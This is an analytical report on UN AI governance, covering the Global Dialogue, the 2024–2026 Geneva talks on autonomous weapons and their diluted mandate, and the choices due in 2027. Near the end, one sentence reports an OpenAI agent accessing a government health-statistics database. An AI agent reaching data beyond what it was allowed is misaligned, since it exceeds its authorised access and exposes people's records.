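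The same coalitions made procedural complaints that the organisers could act on without anybody's consent. They asked for visa help for participants from developing countries, confirmation of speakers at least two weeks ahead, and a way for those who did not get the floor to contribute. These requests are modest, but they matter because the main argument for the meeting is that everyone can take part.

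The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) identifies a deeper problem that better organisation would not solve. The Dialogue is legitimate because every country can join, but this also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum that all of them accept. The problem is worse in the weapons talks, where any of the 128 parties can block even a minimal agreement.

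Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) predicts that the Dialogue will do little about the technological dominance of the United States and China, but could help other countries link their existing initiatives, build capacity and develop shared baselines for safety. Linking initiatives is well within the Dialogue's powers. However, governments would have to agree on shared safety baselines, and the summary does not list safety among the areas where they were converging.

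The three international lawyers are more pessimistic about principles but more hopeful about technology. They say that dialogues "are not concurrent monologues" and look for a subject on which governments share enough understanding for a real discussion. They rule out human rights and basic principles of governance, and choose universal access to AI together with each country's ability to set conditions for it. This subject fits the UN's development work and, they think, could lead to commitments.

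They are right about the demand. Governments asked for access and capacity in the consultations, in their speeches and, as far as one can tell, in the passages of the summary that they influenced most. But access may look like common ground partly because nobody in Geneva had to provide it. Somebody would have to pay for the data centres, and the Dialogue has no money. The most advanced chips and models come from a few companies, mostly American, and the American government restricts some of their exports for security reasons. Once a draft text named the technology to be shared and the countries that should share it, access could become as divisive as human rights.

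## The autonomous weapons talks agree a text but no treaty mandate, 2024 to November 2026

By the time governments held the first AI Dialogue, delegations in Geneva had been arguing over a draft text on autonomous weapons for about two years. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) had given their expert group until the end of 2026 to agree on a set of elements, and the group finished on 4 September.

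### A draft to bargain over

During the second session of 2024, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, suggested working from a single "rolling text". He combined governments' proposals into one draft and revised it after the delegations went through it. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists full versions from November 2024 and May 2025, and partial revisions from during the sessions, some only a day apart. In den Bosch recalled at a preparatory meeting that the group had spent 30 days in formal meetings over the three years, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

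A single draft gave supporters something specific to endorse. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to "move ahead towards negotiations", as Reaching Critical Will (2025) reported. Two months later 44 states, including countries with sizeable militaries such as France, Germany, Italy and Pakistan, signed a working paper with the same message. However, they had offered to negotiate "an instrument", which a government could support without accepting that it should be binding.

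The working paper went to the CCW's annual meeting on 12 November 2025, which lasted 31 minutes. The parties had planned three days but cut the meeting to one, skipped the general debate and adopted a report that set the dates for 2026. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, adds that finding anyone willing to preside over the Review Conference seemed difficult. The Eastern European states gave up their turn to nominate a president, and the job passed to the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, but a Swiss ambassador, Julien Thöni, eventually presided.

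Support for negotiating on the basis of the draft grew quickly in 2026. At the end of 2025, 46 states were ready to do so, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring team of Stop Killer Robots. Another 26 joined in March, many through a statement by the African parties, and four more joined by September. Of these 76 states, 70 were parties to the CCW, or 55% of its 128 parties.

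The states that spoke most often were more evenly divided. Of the 26 most frequent speakers in March, 13 supported a binding instrument, 8 did not and 5 had not declared a position. Russia spoke the most. A count of all supporters therefore makes a treaty look closer than it would have seemed to someone in the room.

Delegations at the March session were also still far apart on the central question of human control. The United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Some delegations argued that human control was not a concept in the existing law of war. Pakistan replied that states should ask whether the safeguards could deal with this century's problems, not whether the words had appeared in an earlier treaty. Belgium warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus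 spree".

Varella connects the American position with a dispute at home. A few weeks earlier, the Pentagon had pressed Anthropic to change its terms of use, which prohibit using its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The company refused, and the government designated it a "supply chain risk". This dispute can hardly be the origin of the American objection, because the delegation had already insisted on removing "human control" from the group's report in 2019, though the timing does suggest a link.

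### What the elements contain

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, has five parts, which cover the description of the weapons, the general law, prohibitions and human control, precautions from design to use, and accountability. It follows the two-tier approach of prohibitions and regulations.

The prohibitions mostly restate the law of war. They ban the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering, or otherwise cannot comply with that law. Another provision bans using them if nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. Russia had tried to delete a very similar sentence in 2023, so including the provision was a small success for the majority.

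Under the regulations, states "should" limit the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a system can carry out by itself. They should ensure that a system cannot significantly change its own mission, for example by learning during the operation, without human intervention, and that somebody can deactivate it in time. They should also limit the weapons to attacking "military objects", which, taken literally, excludes attacks on soldiers. Most of these measures would constrain armed forces more than the prohibitions do, but the delegations wrote them as recommendations.

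All of this was provisional, because the draft opens with the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Delegations often negotiate on these terms so that they can make concessions without committing themselves too early, but the terms also let any delegation reopen an agreed paragraph on the last day.

The table compares the December draft with the report adopted in September 2026, using what governments and Human Rights Watch (2026) disclosed about the final text.

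| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the weapons | Systems that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator" | A working description of what a system "is capable of" |
| Prohibitions | No use of systems that cannot comply with the law of war | Restrictions on such systems kept |
| Human control | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
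| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Removed |
| Design and development | Developers must take the prohibitions and requirements into account | Reference removed |
| Relevant law | International law, "in particular" the law of war | Only the law of war |
| Modified weapons | States should review major changes to targeting functions | Left for future talks |

The change in word order on human control probably made agreement possible. In "human judgement and control", the word "human" applies to both nouns. In "control and human judgment", the phrase that the American and Turkish delegates both used for the final text, it clearly applies only to "judgment", so the United States could accept the text without accepting "human control". Human Rights Watch still read the report as affirming "human control and judgment", and France's delegate said that it reaffirmed human control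 over the weapons. Each government could claim the reading it preferred. That ambiguity helps to get a report adopted, but it makes it harder for a commander to know what the rule requires.

The description of the weapons is a clearer gain, since the group had failed to agree on one in 2023. Before the adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch read into the record an explanation that whether a system fits the description depends on what it can do, not on its purpose. A weapon seems to fall outside the description if the people planning the attack have themselves identified the particular enemy formation it is sent against. It falls inside if they specify only a category, such as tanks, and let the system find and choose the individual targets. A state can still reopen the question, because the description is without prejudice to future understandings, but it will be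 harder to claim that the subject of the talks is unclear.

### The last day of the expert group

According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch opened the final session on 31 August 2026 by reminding delegations that they had to produce a set of elements, "Nothing less, but also nothing more". Agreement was still in doubt on the last day. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that a majority supported the draft but that, according to two diplomatic sources, the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions.

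The Washington Post later described how these changes were made, based on documents and three people with knowledge of the talks. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported the Post's findings in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026). The delegations met in private, with the UN's cameras off and campaigners out of the room. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, almost twice as many people as other delegations had, and edited so fast that smaller delegations could not keep up.

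They removed requirements for the weapons to work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way. They also removed a requirement for humans to review targets selected by an AI system, the change that IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reports first. Human Rights Watch also lists "explainability" and "traceability" among the deletions. None of these four terms was in the December draft, so the majority had apparently strengthened the text during 2026 and then lost the additions on the final day. The loss is therefore somewhat smaller than it sounds, at least compared with the text at the start of the year.

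The American deletions seem odd, because a 2023 Pentagon directive contained several similar provisions. But President Trump had ordered the directive updated in June 2026, and by late September the Pentagon had not published the new version. Officials may have been reluctant to accept an international text with requirements they were reconsidering at home.

In the evening the chair "stopped the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and called the delegations back for half past seven. They adopted the report that night. Just 53 states had spoken at the formal meetings by that morning. The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) therefore overstates the support when it announces that 128 states had agreed on a roadmap, since the rest had at most raised no objection.

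Türkiye recorded its reservations before the group adopted the report. Its delegate said that every "must" in the text only restated existing obligations, and only for the states that already had them. The delegate added that the references to control did not require constant human control, and that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. Türkiye then let the report pass, as dissatisfied governments often do with texts in the General Assembly.

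Opinions on the result depended on what people compared it with. At the preparatory meeting the following week, the American delegate praised a "significant accomplishment", and in den Bosch called the elements a "monumental result". Austria's delegate complained that important paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had raised changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on how to apply human control. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

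The deletions also weakened the case for a treaty. The 76 states had endorsed drafts up to 31 August, not the report of 4 September. They now had to argue for a treaty based on a text that several of them considered too weak.

### The Review Conference, 16 to 21 November 2026

The expert group had asked the Review Conference to endorse the elements and to decide "by consensus" how the work should continue. Thöni opened the conference on Monday 16 November. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the campaign for a binding protocol, which they wanted the parties to negotiate within a year. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting, says Russia used stalling tactics from the opening day.

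On Wednesday, Brazil's delegate reminded the conference that the weapons were already in use and said, "We are late in developing these norms". ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a Red Cross warning published the same day, called on states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Around midweek, campaigners published their count of supporting states in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

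The title slightly overstates the count, since some of the 98 were only open to the idea, according to Jurist. Still, if all 98 were parties to the CCW, they made up about three quarters of its members, enough for a two-thirds majority in almost any other UN meeting.

The United States proposed taking five years to work out a mandate. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who had worked on the cluster munitions treaty, dismissed this and said that states could negotiate a treaty in 15 months. The cluster munitions talks took about that long, but the main military powers had stayed away from them. Talks that included Russia and the United States would almost certainly take longer.

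On Friday, the last scheduled day, the exclusion of several non-member countries from the negotiations led to a protest in the chamber, and the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair. The talks then went on through the night. Løvold had earlier reported that a committee chair had proposed treaty talks that would conclude by 2028. During the night, delegates replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate".

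The conference adopted the result just before five. In 2027 and 2028, the expert group is "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument whose legal force the parties left open. According to Jurist, the group will recommend at the end whether the parties should adopt a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

### Who blocked the treaty mandate

News reports differ on who was responsible for the collapse. Bot Mutiny's headline attributes it to Russian objections. A Swissinfo report, which Ziegler (2026) reproduces in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, names only the United States among the opponents. Jurist and Løvold blame both countries.

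The governments' own statements in September support Jurist and Løvold. The table lists statements from the transcript of the preparatory meeting alongside press accounts of the conference.

| Country | At the preparatory meeting in September | At the conference in November |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Saw no convincing argument for new restrictions; wanted the group to "remain a forum for discussions" | Raised procedural objections and argued that existing law was enough |
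| United States | Wanted several years, more sessions and expert subgroups | Preferred voluntary norms and proposed five years |
| China | Supported further rules and a mandate acceptable to all | Expressed support for a new protocol, or willingness to consider one |
| Britain | Wanted a mandate with broad support | Preferred a non-binding agreement |
| France | Could accept a negotiating mandate, but would settle for one that everyone accepted | Preferred a non-binding agreement |

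Russia openly rejected the aim of a treaty. The United States did not rule one out, but its delegate described what the group would need in order "to develop an instrument", and meeting those conditions would have postponed any decision for years. In November it preferred voluntary norms, so it too was unwilling to approve treaty negotiations.

Unnamed diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering in bad faith, whereas the American delegates were looking for a statement that everyone could accept. Some of these diplomats may have found it easier to blame Russia than an ally, but their description of Russia fits its record of procedural disputes since 2019, and Jurist also reported procedural objections. Russia was probably responsible for much of the lost time.

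Even if Russia had withdrawn its objections, the talks would not have produced a treaty mandate. The United States opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, Türkiye had said in September that the group's work should not lead to such a treaty, and India had asked for more time to deliberate. Under the consensus rule, any one of these countries could have blocked the mandate.

China's position is harder to judge. It welcomed the September report and said it supported the "continuous development of rules", but it was not among the 44 states behind the 2025 working paper. A government risks little by supporting a protocol while it can rely on others to block it. China has not yet had to choose between a specific prohibition and one of its own weapons programmes.

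France and Germany endorsed negotiations on "an instrument" in 2025, but in November the Guardian listed them among the countries that resisted being bound by a new law. Both reports can be true, because an instrument may be a political declaration, which is not legally binding. For the same reason, it is hard to tell from the counts of supporters, which range from 76 to 98, how many countries would vote for a treaty.

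The American position may still change. Presidents Trump and Xi met during the week of the conference, and the United States said the two sides had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons. The American delegation had refused to accept the term "human control" in March. If the two countries agreed on what it means, the expert group would have a much better chance of writing it into a text, although Russia could still block that text.

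### What the new mandate is worth

The Swiss foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward" and pointed out that the parties had agreed to begin drafting an instrument. Thöni noted that the consensus rule had prevented an immediate treaty mandate. Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre* (2026), a Swiss news agency report, also described the decision as laying the foundations of a framework, but acknowledged that a binding agreement remained out of reach.

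The Red Cross said it regretted that the parties had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots called the result the lowest common denominator and said the diluted mandate would delay prohibitions on autonomous weapons that target people. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, complained that states had agreed "to just talk about this for the 14th year".

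Switzerland chaired the conference and had an obvious reason to praise its outcome. But in September its delegate had said that Switzerland's aim was a binding instrument and that "more of the same" would not be enough. The mandate narrowly meets that standard. The parties had already used the verb "elaborate" in the 2021 mandate, but then they applied it to "possible measures". In 2023 they asked for the "elements of an instrument", and now they have asked for the instrument itself. Tegmark's phrase "just talk" is therefore a little unfair.

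A UN mandate to "elaborate" an instrument can also lead to a binding treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the resulting treaty in 2024. However, the Assembly had specified a convention from the start, and the committee could decide by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. The CCW parties did not specify a treaty or any way to proceed if a state objects. A state that dislikes the new instrument can resist it paragraph by paragraph during the drafting, when the group recommends its legal form, and when the parties decide whether to adopt it.

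Of the three kinds of failure, this comes closest to an empty decision. The seven leading states had asked for a binding protocol within a year, but they got two years of drafting with no promise that the result would be binding. No armed force has to change what it does in the meantime. The decision still has some substance, because the expert group must now write a whole instrument and starts with an agreed description of the weapons. The Sixth Review Conference in 2021 had neither. It is too early to say whether states will ignore the instrument, because it does not exist yet.

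The CCW's drafting advanced further between 2024 and 2026 than in the ten years before, so "paralysis" now describes only the parties' inability to decide on binding rules. The Guardian reported that the CCW had passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. That leaves out the 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war, but the parties have not added another in the 23 years since.

Supporters of a treaty also have to decide whether the drafting is worth their time. In September, Panama's delegate doubted that a group without a negotiating mandate was worth keeping, and wanted to limit it to five days a year if its task barely changed. The delegate also suggested looking at the Article 8 route to a negotiating conference. By then, seventy parties, enough to call such a conference, had endorsed the expert group's earlier drafts as a basis for negotiation. But in November the seven leading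 states accepted the weaker mandate and kept the talks in their existing forum.

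## The two decisions due in 2027

In 2027, while the expert group on autonomous weapons starts drafting its instrument, governments are supposed to agree on common understandings about the priorities for international AI governance. The General Assembly may also decide that year whether the AI Panel and the Global Dialogue continue. Objectors will have more to oppose than in the two bodies' first year, when governments had little to approve.

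### The calendar

On 16 October 2026, the Assembly's president appointed two UN ambassadors, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea, as Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They will also run the consultations on the common understandings. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) places the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, so they have about eleven months. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain took eight months to negotiate the founding resolution.

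| Date | Event | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | A new Secretary-General takes office | Inherits the progress report for the review |
| 3–4 May 2027 | Second Dialogue, New York | The Panel presents its next annual report |
| September 2027 | Review of the Global Digital Compact | Governments receive the common understandings; the Assembly may decide on continuation |
| 2028 | Third Dialogue, in Geneva if the alternation continues | Needs new Co-Chairs |
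| February 2029 | The Panel members' terms end | The Assembly must appoint successors |

Governments agreed in the Compact to base the review on a progress report by the Secretary-General, according to the United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 13*. António Guterres promoted a global AI fund and a child safety pledge at the first Dialogue, but his successor may care less about either.

*UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* (Schoemaker, 2026) warned that governments might settle the most important question before the new Secretary-General starts, through a procedural decision on the scope of a review "that almost nobody is watching". If they limited the review to older subjects such as internet access, the common understandings would reach a meeting with little time for them. Schoemaker works for the UN's university and so has some stake in the UN's role.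 But the warning fits what happened in the weapons talks, where Russia used disputes over agendas and meeting days to slow the work. In the Assembly, though, a majority can end such a dispute by voting.

The Dialogue also received no new regular funds, as Camelli and de Mooij (2026) point out in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI* notes that the UN is short of money for development and humanitarian aid as well. A government's request for an AI budget in September 2027 would therefore compete for money with programmes that many of the Dialogue's supporters depend on.

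### What happens if one state refuses

The founding resolution has no voting rule for the common understandings. The UN General Assembly's June 2025 draft provided for an Assembly resolution on AI governance, which would have come under the Assembly's ordinary voting rules. The facilitators satisfied opponents of that resolution by replacing it with a looser text, but this meant those voting rules no longer applied.

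Chairs of UN consultations usually circulate a draft, revise it after hearing complaints, and then set a deadline for objections, as the facilitators did in July 2025. A state that objects in time blocks that draft, but the consultations can continue. Williams and Cha could then cut the text until the objector accepted it, which is how the weapons talks produced many of their reports, or they could publish it on their own authority, as with the summary of the first Dialogue. The review could still use a chairs' text, but not as one that governments had agreed to.

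They could also persuade the objector to let the text pass and record its reservations. If that failed, any government could submit the text to the Assembly as a draft resolution and try to win a majority.

Recorded reservations are probably the best fallback, because the text keeps its content and can still reasonably be called common. But they require some goodwill from the objector. If American diplomats participate seriously in the 2027 consultations, they will have concessions to protect, as they did with the founding resolution, and will be more likely to let a text pass.

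### Three outcomes for the common understandings

The most likely result is a thin text that everyone accepts. The first Co-Chairs' four areas of convergence, which the UN Innovation Network reproduces, provide plenty of material for one. The sentences on capacity-building and on protecting children would need little editing. But governments are supposed to agree on "priority areas", and the Center on International Cooperation quotes the same Co-Chairs as finding that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Governments could most easily avoid that disagreement by calling every subject a priority. An early sign of this would be a first draft that lists all seven subjects from the founding resolution without ranking them or assigning any tasks.

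Such a text would probably avoid the hardest questions about safety. An EJIL: Talk! post by three lawyers found that participants at the first Dialogue said very little about which forum should keep AI from becoming a risk to peace or security.

The nearest precedent in the weapons talks is the 2019 list of guiding principles, which some governments cited two years later as a reason not to go further. A weak list of AI priorities could similarly limit what governments will discuss at later Dialogues.

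Supporters who wanted a stronger text could put it to a vote and adopt it without the United States. Interest in the subject is high, with AI coming up in 128 of the 194 statements at the Assembly's general debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The closest parallel is the Assembly's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, which passed easily but did not bring the United States any closer to a treaty in Geneva.

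A large majority is not guaranteed either, as the 57 votes against Russia's AI draft in November 2026 showed. A stronger text would need sponsors trusted by both Europe and the developing countries. A government circulating its own draft before Williams and Cha finish theirs would be a sign that a vote is coming. So would American diplomats staying away from the consultations.

If governments agree on nothing, the closest precedent is December 2021, when the expert group adopted a few paragraphs and its chair published the rest as his own summary. The timing of the first draft should give some warning of that outcome. In 2025, 160 days passed between the first full draft of the founding resolution and its adoption. At that pace, governments would need a full draft by 23 April 2027, ten days before the Dialogue opens, to reach agreement by the end of September. A short list of priorities may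 need less time than a resolution, but agreement by September will be difficult if there is still no draft when delegates arrive in New York in May.

### Does a third Dialogue need permission?

In paragraph 5 of the founding resolution, the UN General Assembly decided to convene the Dialogue every year and gave no end date. In paragraph 6 it chose locations only for 2026 and 2027, describing these as initial arrangements. Only one more Dialogue has a date and a place, although the Panel's members serve until February 2029.

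Joris de Mooij's article for the Center on International Cooperation refers to what the Dialogue might become "beyond its current mandate", which could suggest an expiry date. But he also considers both bodies "firmly in place". A third Dialogue would not need a vote, since the Assembly's president can appoint its Co-Chairs under paragraph 7.

The Panel continues after its current members' terms end in February 2029. But the Assembly asked the Secretary-General for only one open call and one list of 40 names, and it made no arrangements for successors or reappointments. Whatever governments decide in September 2027, the Assembly will therefore have to appoint people again or leave the Panel without members. The first open call took place in the autumn before the appointments, so the next would have to start in about autumn 2028.

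### Three outcomes for the Panel and the Dialogue

| Outcome | Nearest precedent in the weapons talks | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Governments agree to continue both bodies, with no new money or tasks | In November 2018 the CCW parties renewed the expert group's mandate but cut its days from ten to seven | Proposals to "streamline" the Dialogue or hold it less often |
| The Assembly continues them by a vote, with the United States against | In 2024 the Assembly called the New York consultations on autonomous weapons over three objections | The United States requests a vote on the procedure for the review |
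| The Assembly makes no decision | In 2017 the expert group had a mandate but lost five of its ten days because the CCW was short of money | No Co-Chairs for a third Dialogue by the end of November 2027 |

The date in the last row follows past practice. The Assembly's president appointed the first pair of Co-Chairs on 31 October 2025 and the second in mid-October 2026. A delay in 2027 could just mean the president is waiting for the review to finish, but a long one would suggest that governments doubt whether the third Dialogue will take place.

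Both bodies will most likely continue on much the same terms, with or without a vote. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that the frameworks developed by the G7, the G20, the OECD and the Council of Europe apply only to small groups of states. If the Dialogue ended, countries outside those groups would lose one of their few chances to take part in international talks on AI governance, and they have more than enough votes to keep it.

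A bigger danger is that governments keep the bodies but shrink them. Digital Watch's *TikTok nears US takeover deal as Washington secures control*, a page that also carries other digital policy news, reports that participants at a UN meeting in Geneva wanted to avoid duplication between the Compact and an older digital process. This concern is reasonable in an organisation short of cash, but a government that wanted fewer Dialogues could also use it to argue for cutting them.

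The United States could lose a vote on continuation without much embarrassment, since it has been outvoted at the UN before. Digital Watch reports that the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development, which is meant to contribute to the Compact review, adopted one draft resolution by 33 votes to 1, with the United States opposed.

If the Assembly made no decision, it could return to the subject whenever a majority wanted. In the meantime, donors might hesitate to fund a Dialogue whose future was in doubt, and good candidates might not apply for the next Panel.

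Supporters could weaken their own position by treating the September decision as a renewal that the AI bodies, like the expert group, need to survive. If they insisted on every government's permission to continue, they would give objectors bargaining power and get nothing in return.

### Proposals for the second cycle

De Mooij suggests that Williams and Cha use the Panel's work as a "trusted scientific compass" for the consultations and the design of the Dialogue. An agenda based on published findings would be harder to dismiss as one bloc's demands. But evidence could not have settled the Geneva dispute over human control, and it will not settle who should pay for poorer countries' computing power.

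The Panel's next report could also come too late to shape the agenda. The Panel published its first report only five days before the first Dialogue. If the next one arrives just before 3 May, the Co-Chairs will have to rely on the July 2026 report and the thematic briefs.

A smaller agenda might help more. In February 2026, Cha, Kenya's ambassador and a British diplomat co-hosted a meeting of diplomats, experts and companies. According to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), participants agreed that the Dialogue's agenda should be "selective and phased" and linked the Dialogue's credibility to concrete outcomes, "even if incremental". They also called the lack of shared definitions of harm and shared evaluation methods a major gap.

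Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a common definition of an AI incident would suit this approach. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, the Center on International Cooperation reports another recent case, which Australia's prime minister disclosed on 23 September 2026, in which an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Like the blinding laser protocol, a definition would be narrow and require few concessions from the main powers, although the United States might prefer to settle the matter with China alone.

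Participants at the February meeting also warned strongly against "mandate drift". This is sensible for a forum that has two days a year and no budget. However, Russia made a similar argument in 2019, objecting that the expert group could not change its own mandate. An opponent of the common understandings could use the warning against any substantive text.

The months between meetings could matter more than the meetings. According to the Center on International Cooperation, those months will determine whether the Dialogue can turn broad participation into common political understanding. Groups of willing states could use the time to go ahead on a subject without waiting for the others, then report back in New York. The coalition on children's rights that governments launched in July 2026 could do this. It has a better chance than most of winning wider support because the United States has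 already accepted commitments on child safety in the G7.

The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions give reason to hope that willing states can act together, but less reason to hope that they can persuade objectors to join. Small countries can also be at a disadvantage when work moves into informal groups, especially if an AI coalition has no money for travel or, like the expert group's informal sessions, no interpretation.

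Camelli and de Mooij propose a much larger plan, a "Global AI Governance Roadmap" that governments would negotiate over the first two Dialogues. Its six annexes would cover testing the most advanced models, reliable information, access to computing power, AI in public administration, compatible national rules, and options for future institutions. They argue that governments made progress on issues such as climate change, migration and health only after combining scattered initiatives in a single framework. Migration is an awkward example, because the United States voted against the 2018 migration compact, which the Assembly endorsed by 152 votes to 5.

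The schedule looks unrealistic. The expert group needed 30 days of formal meetings over three years to agree on one set of elements, and governments have until September 2027 to produce six annexes they have not begun to negotiate. The design also resembles the CCW, where a state can decline a new protocol but can also stop all the others from adopting it. Annexes would make agreement on AI easier only if governments accepted from the start that a state could stay out of an annex but not block it.
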